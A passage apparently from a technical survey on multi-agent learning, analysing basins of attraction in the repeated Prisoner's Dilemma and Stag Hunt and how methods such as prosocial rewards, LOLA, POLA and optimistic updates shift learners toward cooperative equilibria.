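Most learners so far either met once or played many rounds without remembering earlier ones. Memory can turn a game with one equilibrium into a coordination game. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so a single round has one equilibrium, mutual defection, and gradient learners reach it from every start.

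Players who meet repeatedly can each decide whether to cooperate based on what the other did before. Cooperating may be the best response to a partner who retaliates against defection, but defecting is the best response to one who always defects.

### A Stag Hunt between two strategies

Suppose each player picks one of two strategies before the first round. Always Defect defects in every round. Grim Trigger cooperates until either player defects, and then defects forever. The players discount the future, weighting a payoff t rounds away by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ turns it into an average per round.

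Two Grim players earn 3 in every round. Always Defect against Grim earns 5 once and 1 from then on, an average of 5(1 − γ) + γ = 5 − 4γ. Grim against Always Defect earns 0 once and then 1, an average of γ. This gives player 1 the following payoffs:

| | Partner: Grim | Partner: Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim** | 3 | γ |
| **Always Defect** | 5 − 4γ | 1 |

If the partner plays Grim with probability q, the advantage of Grim over Always Defect is

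3q + γ(1 − q) − (5 − 4γ)q − (1 − q) = (3γ − 1)q − (1 − γ),

and the indifference threshold is

p* = (1 − γ)/(3γ − 1).

The threshold is below 1 only if γ is above 1/2. When γ is below 1/2, Grim is not an equilibrium, because the 2 points a defector gains immediately outweigh the later losses. At γ = 5/9 the advantage is (2/9)(3q − 2), which is 2/9 of the advantage in the running Stag Hunt. Two learners choosing between Grim and Always Defect therefore follow the same paths as learners in the Stag Hunt, but more slowly.

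| Discount γ | Threshold p* | Grim's share under direct ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5/9 | 0.667 | 22.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.273 | 85.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 99.3% |

At γ = 0.9, both players start above the threshold in 88.6% of the square, so Grim's share is at least 88.6% under every noiseless rule that always shifts probability towards the better action. Always Defect's basin vanishes as γ approaches 1, a result that *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) credits to Myerson.

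### Predicting what people do

Experimental economists use the same threshold to predict human cooperation. In their experiments, γ is usually the probability that the game continues for another round. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2007), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had subjects play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. As subjects gained experience, cooperation fell where it could not be an equilibrium, but did not always rise where it could. Their survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), likewise finds that cooperation is more likely when an equilibrium can support it, but that this does not guarantee it.

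A subject who believes that the partner will play Grim with probability below p* does better with Always Defect. Economists call this interval of beliefs, from 0 to p*, the basin of attraction of Always Defect. People cooperate less in games where the interval is wide, because cooperating then takes more confidence in the partner. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the interval's width to measure strategic uncertainty in two-player games and then generalises the measure. Always Defect is risk-dominant when p* is above one half, which here means γ below 0.6.

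This basin is a set of beliefs, and its definition doesn't involve a learning rule. It coincides with a learning basin in one case, when members of a single population meet at random and gradually switch to the better strategy. For two separate learners at γ = 0.9, this basin covers 5.9% of beliefs, but direct ascent leads to Always Defect from only 0.7% of starting policies.

### Other strategies change the basins

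Both figures assume that the players consider only Grim and Always Defect. Adding or replacing a strategy can change the basins greatly. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* proves that Grim's basin can be arbitrarily small when players are patient and sometimes make mistakes. The rival strategy in the proof cooperates again after a round of mutual defection. After a mistake, two Grim players are stuck with a payoff of 1, while two players using the rival strategy soon return to 3.

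In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) consider all deterministic strategies that remember one round. Three of them can form an equilibrium when both players use the same strategy: Always Defect, Grim and Win-Stay Lose-Shift, the same three as in Barfuss and Meylahn's experiments. Whether Win-Stay Lose-Shift forms an equilibrium depends on the payoffs. A player who defects against it once gets 5, then 1 while both defect, and then 3 again, instead of 3 every round. Defecting therefore gains 2 at once and loses 2 a round later, which is profitable for every γ below 1. With the payoffs used here, only Grim and Always Defect can form such an equilibrium.

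A longer memory adds equilibria. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) describes a delayed Grim strategy that reacts to the round before last. A defector earns the payoff of 5 twice before the punishment starts, so this strategy is an equilibrium only if γ exceeds √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, compared with 1/2 for ordinary Grim.

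Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, calculate a boundary for a larger set of strategies. Each member of a large population follows a fixed sequence of m actions, then repeats the last one forever. Whenever two partners' actions differ, both restart their sequences. Cooperation can survive if the sequences open with a few rounds of mutual defection, which a defector must repeat after every restart.

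The cooperative sequence closest to pure defection defects m − 1 times and then cooperates. Under the replicator dynamics, the ratio of pure defectors to players of this sequence depends on no other strategy's payoffs. It rises when it exceeds

φ = [(R − P)(γ + γ² + … + γᵐ⁻¹) + R − T]/P,

where T, R and P are the payoffs 5, 3 and 1. For γ near 1 this is 2(m − 2). If only these two strategies are present, the cooperative one therefore spreads once its share is above 1/(2m − 3), which is one third for m = 3 and one seventeenth for m = 10. For m = 2 it never spreads.

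With many sequences available, the population tends to settle on ones that delay cooperation longer than necessary. These have lower payoffs than the best cooperative sequence but larger basins, like hare in the Stag Hunt. Russell, Leung and Turrini also prove that this game has no exact potential when m is at least 2. We therefore can't rule out cycles as we did in the Stag Hunt, by arguing that learners always increase a shared potential function.

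### The return of a memory-one policy

A memory-one policy gives a probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four outcomes of the last round: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action first. A softmax learner adjusts one logit for each of these five situations rather than choosing between named strategies. The policies of two learners are then a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the basins are regions of that space.

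The expected return has an exact formula. If the players cooperate with probabilities x and y after some outcome, the next outcome is CC with probability xy, CD with probability x(1 − y), DC with probability (1 − x)y and DD with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). The four rows of this kind, one for each outcome, form a matrix P. (The partner's memory lists its own action first, so what player 1 remembers as CD, player 2 remembers as DC.) Let p₀ be the vector of probabilities for the first round's outcome and r = (3, 0, 5, 1) the vector of player 1's payoffs. The probabilities t rounds later are p₀ᵀPᵗ, so the discounted return is

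V = p₀ᵀ(I + γP + γ²P² + …)r = p₀ᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹r.

Differentiating V gives the exact gradient, without sampling. For the logit that belongs to situation s, the gradient is

d(s) · x(s)(1 − x(s)) · A(s).

Here x(s) is the probability of cooperating in s, and A(s) is the advantage of cooperating there, including its effect on later rounds. The new factor, d(s), is the discounted number of times the players expect to be in s. Because of it, learners hardly change what they do in situations that rarely arise.

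### Why an even mix leads to defection

A partner who ignores the past cannot reward cooperation or punish defection, so each round is a separate Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both players cooperate with probability one half in every situation. Cooperating then earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, so A(s) is −1.5 everywhere and all ten logits fall. At γ = 0.9, d(s) is 1 for the first round and 2.25 for each of the four remembered outcomes.

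To reverse this drift, the partner has to respond strongly to what the learner does. Let the partner cooperate with probability a after the learner cooperated and b after it defected, averaging one half, and let the learner still mix evenly. Cooperating costs the learner 1.5 now and raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by a − b. The partner's cooperation is worth 3 to a learner who cooperates in that round and 4 to one who defects, or 3.5 on average. Cooperating therefore pays only if

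3.5γ(a − b) > 1.5.

At γ = 0.9, a − b must exceed 0.476, for example with a = 0.74 and b = 0.26, which correspond to logits of about 1.04 and −1.04. Small neural-network initialisations might produce starting logits with a standard deviation of 0.1, in which case practically no partner is that responsive.

Patience barely lowers this requirement, since a − b must still be above 3/7 as γ approaches 1. The threshold falls to zero in the two-strategy game, but that game assumes partners who punish defection with certainty, and a learner that starts near an even mix does not.

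The responsiveness to past play that could support cooperation grows during training, but too slowly to prevent defection. In a rough numerical solution starting from an exactly even mix at γ = 0.9, the probability of cooperating after mutual defection falls fastest, because mutual defection becomes the most common outcome. When that probability has dropped to about 6%, the players still cooperate about a fifth of the time after a round in which one of them defected, and about a third of the time after mutual cooperation. Cooperating after mutual defection still does not raise a player's return, so the pair goes on to defect.

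Learning also barely changes some of a cooperative pair's probabilities. Once two players nearly always cooperate, they rarely reach the situations in which they would punish, so the gradients for those situations nearly vanish. Many punishments milder than Grim's can also sustain cooperation. Suppose the partner always cooperates after mutual cooperation and cooperates with probability g after anything else. A player who defects forever then averages 5(1 − γ) + γ(1 + 4g), which is no more than 3 as long as g is at most 1 − 1/(2γ). At γ = 0.9, the partner can cooperate after 44% of defections and still make permanent defection unprofitable. Cooperation therefore corresponds to a large set of resting points, and experimenters measuring its basin should label runs by how the players behave, not by how close their policies are to Grim.

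### Experiments with naive learners

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran an early version of this experiment in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, with γ = 0.96. Each player received −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. The two-strategy threshold is (1 − γ)/γ ≈ 0.042, so Grim's share under direct ascent would be 99.7%.

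Pairs of agents, each with a policy of five probabilities, trained from random starts in 50 runs per method. Agents that followed the exact gradient of their own return ended with an average payoff per round of −1.98, as did agents that estimated the gradient from sampled play. Nearly all of them had learned to defect.

The exact-gradient runs had a standard deviation of 0.14. The results fit a single cooperative run in 50, since 49 pairs ending at −2 and one at −1 would give a mean of −1.98 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Foerster and colleagues also report a 20.8% probability of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. That figure cannot be the share of pairs that ended up cooperating through tit-for-tat, because the average payoff would then be about −1.8.

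The gap between about 2% and 99.7% comes from the starting policies. With these payoffs, a learner gains from cooperating with a partner who responds only to its last move if 2γ(a − b) > 1, which requires a − b > 0.52. Randomly initialised partners seldom respond that strongly, and both learners must do so. One cooperative run in 50 gives a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 10.5% for the basin share, for this initialiser only. Foerster and colleagues used the runs as a baseline for LOLA.

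Shcherbinin and colleagues found a similar figure in a version with a fixed number of rounds, where ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation in 8 of 100 seeds (Wilson interval 4.1% to 15.0%). In another implementation of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, their neural agents all ended up defecting. The two sets of runs use different policies and horizons, so their cooperation rates do not estimate the size of the same basin.

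Payoffs can also affect the shape of the basins. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) mapped the final state of another learning model for many starting policies. With payoffs of 5, 4.5, 1 and 0, only full cooperation and full defection were stable, and their basins were simple. The basins were complicated when the game was submodular, meaning that cooperating lowers a player's payoff more against a cooperator than against a defector. Learning could then also end with one player exploiting the other, and near the boundary of the defection basin, small differences in the starting policies changed the outcome. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are submodular, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector.

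### Value learners with two remembered states

The most detailed calculation of basins for learners with memory concerns agents that learn action values instead of policies. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, each agent keeps a table of the estimated return of each action in each state and uses it to choose actions as Barfuss and Meylahn's agents did, exploring with probability ε. The agents hold their policies fixed for a long batch of rounds, while each learns the values of its best reply to the other. After the batch, each agent either moves the values it acts on a fraction α of the way towards the newly learned values or, with a probability called inertia, leaves them unchanged.

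With all four outcomes of the last round as states, there would be 256 pairs of strategies. The analysis merges them into two states, one for rounds in which both players cooperated and one for rounds in which at least one defected. Each agent then has four strategies:

- Always Defect.
- Always Cooperate.
- Grim, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation.
- Anti-Grim, which defects only after mutual cooperation.

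This Grim can forgive. If both players explore at the same moment and cooperate by chance, cooperation resumes.

Always Defect is an equilibrium for every γ. Grim is one only between two limits, which depend on the payoffs and on ε. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the lower limit is

(4 − ε)/((1 − ε)(8 − 3ε)),

which is 0.5 without exploration, 0.563 at ε = 0.1 and 0.642 at ε = 0.2. The upper limit is above 1 for these payoffs and never matters. It does matter with payoffs of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, where at ε = 0.1 Grim is an equilibrium only for γ between 0.289 and 0.966. Above the upper limit, a very patient player facing Grim does better to keep cooperating after a defection and wait for the partner to cooperate by accident. Grim is then no longer the best reply to itself, and only Always Defect remains. (One passage in the paper describes this range as having a unique cooperative equilibrium,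 but the formal result has defection.)

When both equilibria exist, Grim is the best reply to Grim, and Always Defect is the best reply to the other three strategies. If α = 1, agents jump to their best replies. The starting values are random, so each of the 16 pairs of strategies is equally likely. If both players start with Grim, they stay there. In the six pairs where only one player starts with Grim, the outcome depends on who updates first, and each equilibrium is equally likely. In the other nine pairs, both players end up defecting. Grim's basin share is therefore (1 + 6 × ½)/16 = 1/4, whatever the payoffs and the inertia.

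For smaller values of α, this share is between 1/16 and 3/4. It is at least 1/16 because only the pair that starts with two Grim players is certain to reach Grim. It is at most 3/4 because four of the 16 pairs can never reach it. In those four pairs, each player plays Always Defect or Anti-Grim, so both defect after mutual cooperation, and neither gains by stopping.

### Why slow updates favour one basin

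Take a pair in which player 1 starts with Always Defect and player 2 with Grim. They differ only in what they do after mutual cooperation. Let u be the amount by which player 1 values defecting over cooperating in that state, and v the amount by which player 2 values cooperating over defecting. Player 1 faces Grim, so its best reply is Grim, and cooperating is better for it by

G = (4γ − 2)/(1 − γ)

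if exploration is negligible. Player 2 faces a defector, so defecting is better for it by 1, the difference between the payoffs 1 and 0.

When α is small, each valuation approaches its new value along a smooth exponential curve. Player 1 changes its action after time ln(1 + u/G), and player 2 after time ln(1 + v). The pair reaches Grim if player 1 changes first, which requires u/G < v. If u and v are uniform over the same range, this has probability 1 − 1/(2G) when G is at least 1, and G/2 when G is less than 1.

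With α = 1, a single update changes an agent's action regardless of its previous value estimates, so the probability of reaching Grim from this start is 50%. With a small α, the sizes of the value differences matter. The player who has more to gain from switching moves faster, and the pair tends to settle on that player's best reply. At γ = 0.9, G is 16 and the probability of reaching Grim rises to 97%. At γ = 0.55, G is 0.44 and the probability falls to 22%. Slow updates therefore enlarge Grim's basin if G is large and Always Defect's basin if G is small. In the two-strategy game, p* = 1/(1 + G), so slow updates favour that game's risk-dominant equilibrium.

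(The assumption that u and v are uniform is an approximation. If the agents draw the values themselves uniformly, small differences between two values are more common than large ones. This changes the probability by at most about 4 percentage points.)

A start with one Grim player and one Always Cooperate player leads to a similar race. The cooperator has to learn to punish, and Grim has to learn to exploit the cooperator. The cooperator wins with probability 1/4 under the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the pair reaches Grim. If Grim wins, the pair may still reach the cooperative equilibrium later, so 1/4 is only a lower bound for this start. Starts with one Always Cooperate and one Always Defect player reach Grim about 6% of the time at γ = 0.6 and about 42% at γ = 0.9. Combining these gives bounds on Grim's total share:

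| Learners | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between Grim and Always Defect, direct ascent | 50% | 99.3% |
| Value learners, α = 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Value learners, very small α | 16% to 57% | 27% to 67% |

Patience helps the slow value learners much less than the two-strategy game suggests, because only one of their four strategies, Grim, both keeps cooperation going and punishes defection.

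In the limit where γ goes to 1 and then ε to 0, the paper proves that Grim's share is at most 11/16. For some payoffs it also proves a lower bound of up to 3/8, compared with 1/4 for agents that jump. The paper's simulations used exact values instead of sampled play, with 2,000 starts for each combination of settings. Grim's share was 1/4 at α = 1 and stayed within the bounds at the smallest α. In one setting the share rose by nearly 150% as α approached zero. Inertia mattered only at intermediate values of α. Sampled play would add noise, which roughly doubled the share of cooperative runs in Barfuss and Meylahn's experiments with a related algorithm.

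These shares do not carry over to policy gradient. The value learners get an accurate estimate for every state at the end of each batch, so they revise their behaviour in rarely visited states as fast as in common ones. In policy gradient, the factor d(s) slows learning in rarely visited states. The starting policies also differ. A value learner always prefers one action in each state, however small the difference between the actions' values, so a quarter of all starting partners punish defection as Grim does. A softmax learner with small starting logits begins with a policy that hardly depends on past play.

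### Guarantees near each equilibrium

For general repeated games, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* that learning converges when agents who remember a fixed number of past rounds start close enough to a suitable equilibrium. The equilibrium must be strict, so that any deviation by one player lowers that player's payoff, and it must remain an equilibrium after every possible history.

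They show that Q-learning agents keep playing the equilibrium strategies with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if their value tables start near the equilibrium's and their learning rates are small enough. They prove a similar result for the q-replicator family, which includes direct gradient ascent and the replicator. These agents converge to policies that agree with the equilibrium in every situation that occurs in play but may differ from it in situations that never arise, for the same reason that cooperative softmax learners stop adjusting their punishments.

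If the players are patient enough and remember enough rounds, strict equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than it can secure alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so the possible outcomes include 3 each and, for example, 4 for one player and 1.5 for the other, which they would get by alternating between mutual cooperation and one-sided defection. The theorem implies that every such outcome has a basin with positive volume, but it gives no lower bound on the basin's size.

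The theorem also uses a different kind of policy from the one described by five logits. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues define a policy as a probability distribution over complete deterministic strategies. With one remembered round there are 2⁵ = 32 such strategies, so a policy has 31 free parameters. The researchers leave policies that choose separately in each situation to later work. They also name the size and geometry of the basins as an open problem, and suggest interpreting an equilibrium's relative basin size as the likelihood that learning selects it.

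## Changing the learners to reach a better equilibrium

A designer who controls one or both learners can move the boundary between the basins without changing the game. Most methods do this by lowering the indifference threshold, so that a learner starts to prefer stag while its partner is still unlikely to choose it.

### Caring about the partner's payoff

Suppose player 1 maximises 1 − α times its own payoff plus α times its partner's. Peysakhovich and Lerer call such an agent prosocial, and fully prosocial at α = 1/2, where it weighs both payoffs equally. If the partner hunts stag, stag is worth 5 to player 1 and hare is worth 4(1 − α). If the partner hunts hare, stag is worth 4α and hare is worth 2. The advantage of stag is

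y(1 + 4α) + (1 − y)(4α − 2) = 3y − 2 + 4α,

so the threshold is (2 − 4α)/3, which is 2/3 at α = 0, 1/3 at α = 1/4 and 0 at α = 1/2.

Under direct ascent with evenly spread starts, the separatrix is still a line of slope −1 through the point where each player is indifferent. If only player 1 is prosocial, the line is x + y = 2/3 + (2 − 4α)/3. If both are, it is x + y = 2(2 − 4α)/3. The stag shares are:

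| Weight α | Threshold | One prosocial player | Two prosocial players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 50.0% | 77.8% |
| 1/2 | 0 | 77.8% | 100% |
| Slightly above 1/2 | below 0 | 100% | 100% |

One fully prosocial player can be enough to bring both players to the stag equilibrium. A fully prosocial player in effect maximises the pair's total payoff, which is 10 if both hunt stag and 4 otherwise. Hunting stag therefore never lowers the expected total, and raises it whenever the partner might hunt stag too. Once the prosocial player's probability of hunting stag passes 2/3, its partner also earns more by hunting stag, and so learns to do the same.

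At α = 1/2, 22.2% of starts still fail because of a tie. If player 2 stops hunting stag entirely before x reaches 2/3, player 1 becomes indifferent between stag and hare and stops changing its policy. From x = y = 0.2, for example, direct ascent stops with player 1 hunting stag 24.5% of the time and player 2 never hunting it. Any lasting exploration by player 2, or a weight slightly above 1/2, breaks the tie, and every start then reaches the stag equilibrium.

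Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the stag basin grows with either player's α in every generalised Stag Hunt, and that a large enough α in one player leaves joint hunting as the only interior attractor. The weight at which the threshold reaches zero is

α* = (m − g)/(c − g),

where, as before, m is the payoff when both play safe, g the payoff for hunting alone and c the payoff for playing safe while the partner hunts. This is at most 1/2 only if a mismatched pair earns at least as much in total as two hare hunters. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) uses a Stag Hunt that violates this condition badly. Joint hunting pays 4 each, two hare hunters get 1 each, and a lone stag hunter loses 10 while the other player gets 3. The selfish threshold is 11/12 and α* is 11/13. Under direct ascent, one fully prosocial player raises the stag share from 1.4% to only 25%,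 while two raise it to 72%.

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's matrix experiment, c and m are both 1, so α* is 1 and full prosociality only halves the threshold. Prosocial agents reached joint hunting more often than selfish ones, though not always, and one prosocial agent did almost as well as two. The calculation predicts a wider gap between one and two prosocial agents when the game is risky. At g = −1, direct ascent would reach stag from 50% of evenly spread starts with one prosocial agent and 78% with two.

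The result weakened with five players. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed agents on a network, where each chose one action to play against all its neighbours. In a star network, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted, since the outer agents play only with the centre. In a fully connected network, one prosocial agent had little influence. With the running payoffs, a selfish agent there needs its four neighbours to hunt stag with an average probability above 2/3. If one neighbour always hunts stag, the other three still need to average above 5/9, more than an even mix.

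They also tried the weak-link game, in which five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each player's reward is A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Five prosocial players coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium even when A was large. A prosocial player gave half its weight to its own reward and half to the group average, so one more unit of effort lowered its objective by 0.6 instead of 1, before any gain from a higher group minimum. That gain comes only if all the other players choose at least the new effort level. When the other four choose at random, the chance that all of them choose 5 is 1 in 1,296, so raising effort from 4 to 5 increases a prosocial player's expected objective only if A is above about 780.

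Prosocial rewards also helped neural agents in three grid games and a modified version of Pong, but how much they helped depended on how easily exploration found the good outcome. In one grid game, plants are worth more if both agents let them ripen. Random behaviour often lets them ripen, so making just one agent prosocial was useful. In the grid version of the Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearer agent, so the other agent has to wander onto it at the right moment. A single prosocial agent usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it.

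Prosociality lowers the agent's own payoff when the partner doesn't respond. An agent with α above 1/2 earns 0 instead of 2 against someone who always hunts hare. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fully prosocial agent always cooperates, and its selfish partner learns to defect and earns 5 every round.

### Anticipating the partner's next update

A selfish agent can also gain by taking into account that its partner is learning. In LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced, player 1 evaluates its policy against the policy its partner will have after one more gradient step. In the Stag Hunt with direct ascent, that step is η(3x − 2), where η is the size of step that player 1 anticipates. To first order, player 1's payoff after it is

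V₁ + η(3x − 2) · (3x + 2),

because 3x + 2 is the rate at which player 1 gains when player 2 hunts stag more often. The anticipated step depends on x, so player 1 can influence it. Differentiating through the step adds 3η(3x + 2) to player 1's gradient:

dx/dt = 3y − 2 + 3η(3x + 2).

(The original version of LOLA leaves out the term that comes from also differentiating the factor 3x + 2.) The new term is always positive because when player 1 hunts stag more often, player 2 becomes more inclined to hunt stag, which benefits player 1.

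If both players learn this way, the indifference point moves from 2/3 to (2 − 6η)/(3 + 9η) for each player, and the separatrix remains a straight line through it. The stag share rises from 22.2% at η = 0 to 51.4% at η = 0.05 and 74.2% at η = 0.1, and the hare basin vanishes at η = 1/3. These anticipated steps are large compared with ordinary learning rates, which are often 0.01 or less, so a designer who wants a large effect has to make the agents overestimate how fast their partners learn.

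Shcherbinin and colleagues tested a related method, Meta-MAPG, which accounts for several future updates. It adds one correction for the agent's effect on its own future learning and another for its effect on its partner's. In their Stag Hunt, the cooperative basin grew from 27.0% of a 21 × 21 grid of starting policies under ordinary policy gradient to 42.6% under Meta-MAPG. Multiplying the correction's weight by five raised this to 62.8%. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rose from 8% of 100 seeds to 37%.

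They then ran the two corrections separately. The correction for the partner's learning gave 42% in the Stag Hunt and 32% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The own-learning correction gave exactly the same results as ordinary learning in both games. In the running Stag Hunt, the own-learning term is zero under direct ascent because a player's payoff is linear in its own probability, so its next step does not depend on its current probability. With logits the term is nonzero, but it only pulls the policy weakly towards an even mix.

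Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 softmax learners that met in random pairs, and LOLA also promoted cooperation in their Stag Hunt. An agent in such a population rarely meets the same partner twice, so almost all the benefit of its influence goes to other agents. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) used language-model agents in a repeated Stag Hunt. Without shaping, nine of ten runs ended with both agents hunting hare, and the average reward was 1.30. When one agent learned to shape the other's learning, all five runs ended with both hunting stag, with rewards of about 3.96. With only five runs, the Wilson interval for the true success rate extends down to 57%.

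### Why the correction has to end

An agent that keeps adding the correction is no longer climbing its own payoff, so it may stop somewhere that is not an equilibrium. Battle of the Sexes shows this clearly. Player 1, who prefers A, gets an extra term 3η(3x − 1), and player 2, who prefers B, gets 3η(3y − 2). At the corner x = 1, y = 0, where each player insists on its favourite, the two gradients become

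dx/dt = 6η − 1,  dy/dt = 1 − 6η.

If η is above 1/6, neither player moves, because each expects the other to switch, and both get a payoff of zero. With η = 0.2, a pair that starts at x = 0.92, y = 0.1 ends in this state. Ordinary gradient ascent from the same start would take both players to A.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, call this behaviour arrogant. In their example, two people on a tandem face opposite ways and push with forces x and y. Each player's loss is (x + y)² minus twice their own force, so ordinary learning comes to rest wherever x + y = 1. At all of these resting points, LOLA's correction pushes both players to pedal harder. With a learning rate of 0.1, they settle at x + y = 4/3, where each loses 0.44 instead of 0 if they push equally. *COLA* (2022) examines an earlier hypothesis that this happens because the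 agents' assumptions are inconsistent, as each assumes the other is a naive learner when both are shaping. It finds that making the assumptions consistent is not enough to preserve the resting points.

Letcher and colleagues' method automatically shrinks the shaping term if it too strongly opposes an update that anticipates the partner's step without trying to influence it. The method also shrinks the term wherever the ordinary gradients are small. They prove that it converges locally to stable resting points of the original game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned tit-for-tat as well as LOLA did, whereas agents that anticipated without shaping mostly defected.

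Shcherbinin and colleagues use a schedule that applies the correction during a warm-up period and then removes it. If the learners are close enough to the target equilibrium when it ends, ordinary policy gradient does the rest. In their Stag Hunt the schedule made little difference, with 42.5% of 80 seeds reaching cooperation compared with 41.25% when the correction stayed on. The logit version of the LOLA correction suggests why:

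dθ₁/dt = x(1 − x)[3y − 2 + 3ηy²(1 − y)²(3x + 2)].

The factor y²(1 − y)² vanishes when player 2 is certain of its action, so the correction has already faded at both pure equilibria.

The effect nearly disappeared with neural networks. On the Overcooked layout that requires the cooks to cooperate, 4 of 25 runs of ordinary independent learners learned the task, compared with 1 of 25 with the partner-learning correction and none with the schedule. A fixed-length warm-up did not prepare the networks to continue with ordinary learning. On three other cooperative tasks, the methods did about equally well or equally badly.

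### When the same policy learns differently

The logit equation also shows that LOLA depends on how an agent represents its policy. At an even mix in the Stag Hunt, the correction is 10.5η under direct ascent and 10.5η/16 inside the bracket with logits. To turn a player towards stag, η has to exceed 0.048 under direct ascent and 0.76 with logits, although the policies and payoffs are identical. Against a partner who hunts stag only 10% of the time, the correction with logits is nearly eight times smaller than at an even mix.

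*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) showed that whether LOLA learns tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how the policy is parameterised. With one logit for each remembered situation and tuned settings, LOLA learned tit-for-tat in all 20 runs whenever cooperation was worthwhile. Multiplying the parameters by an invertible matrix leaves every policy available, but LOLA then never found tit-for-tat. With neural networks, it often failed when the gain from cooperating was small. Two networks with different weights but identical behaviour also had very different policies after a single LOLA update. An agent that has to infer its partner's policy from observed actions can't know which set of weights to assume.

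Their method, POLA, replaces the gradient step with a small optimisation problem. Player 1 looks for the policy that maximises its return after player 2's anticipated response, minus a penalty for moving far from its current policy. It assumes player 2 solves the same kind of problem. The penalty measures the difference between action probabilities, so two sets of weights that produce the same behaviour lead to the same new behaviour, provided each problem has a unique solution.

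Solving these problems exactly is usually impossible, so Zhao and colleagues approximate the solutions with repeated gradient steps, which require many more simulated games. Agents trained with the approximate version learned tit-for-tat with both logits and neural networks, and transforming the parameters reduced performance only a little. When agents could condition on the whole history of play, POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a partner who always defected. LOLA agents often learned to defect from the start.

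### Judging an action by its better outcomes

Cooperation can also fail because learners discard the best action before their partners have learned to match it. The climbing game is the standard example. Both players receive the same payoff:

| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b | Player 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Player 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

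The best outcome is for both players to choose a. But against a partner who is still choosing at random, player 1 earns −6.3 on average from a, −5.7 from b and 1.7 from c. Player 2 also does best with c, so both move there. From (c, c), player 1 gains by switching to b, and then player 2 gains by doing the same, which raises the payoff from 5 to 6 to 7. They stop at (b, b), where either player would get −30 by switching to a alone. Player 1 prefers a only when player 2 chooses it more than 61% of the time, assuming player 2 splits its remaining probability evenly between b and c.

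This error is called relative overgeneralisation. An agent that averages over its partner's exploration favours actions that do tolerably well whatever the partner does. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) argues that multi-agent policy-gradient methods with strong benchmark results can still settle on a poor joint policy for this reason. It describes three older remedies for agents that learn action values. Distributed Q-learning raises an action's estimated value after a good result and never lowers it. Hysteretic Q-learning uses different learning rates for good and bad results. Lenient agents start out optimistic and gradually shift to ordinary averaging.

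The effect on the Stag Hunt boundary is easy to calculate. Suppose that after a disappointing result a learner lowers its estimate only k times as fast as it would raise it after a good one. Its estimates settle at

stag: 5y / (y + k(1 − y)),  hare: (4y + 2k(1 − y)) / (y + k(1 − y)),

and stag looks better when y is above 2k/(1 + 2k). That is 2/3 for an ordinary learner with k = 1, 1/2 for k = 1/2 and 1/6 for k = 1/10. With k = 1/10, both players are above the threshold in 69.4% of the square, so at least that share of starts leads to stag under any noiseless rule that shifts towards the action with the higher estimate. In the climbing game, player 1's estimates against a random partner at k = 1/10 are 6.7 for a, 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c. Both players prefer a from the start if k is below 1/7.

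Optimism works badly when a good result may be luck. Suppose an action gives a payoff of 10 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise, whatever the partner does. Its average payoff is 1, but a learner with k = 1/10 values it at about 5.3 and would choose it over a guaranteed payoff of 5. Lenient learners partly avoid this problem by becoming realistic later, but they have to find the good equilibrium before then.

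### Cautious learners

Risk-averse agents give extra weight to bad outcomes, which raises the threshold. A common version, entropic risk, replaces an action's average payoff with −(1/τ) times the logarithm of the average of e^(−τ × payoff), where a larger τ means more caution. In the running Stag Hunt, stag is then the better choice when

y/(1 − y) > e^(4τ)(1 + e^(−τ)).

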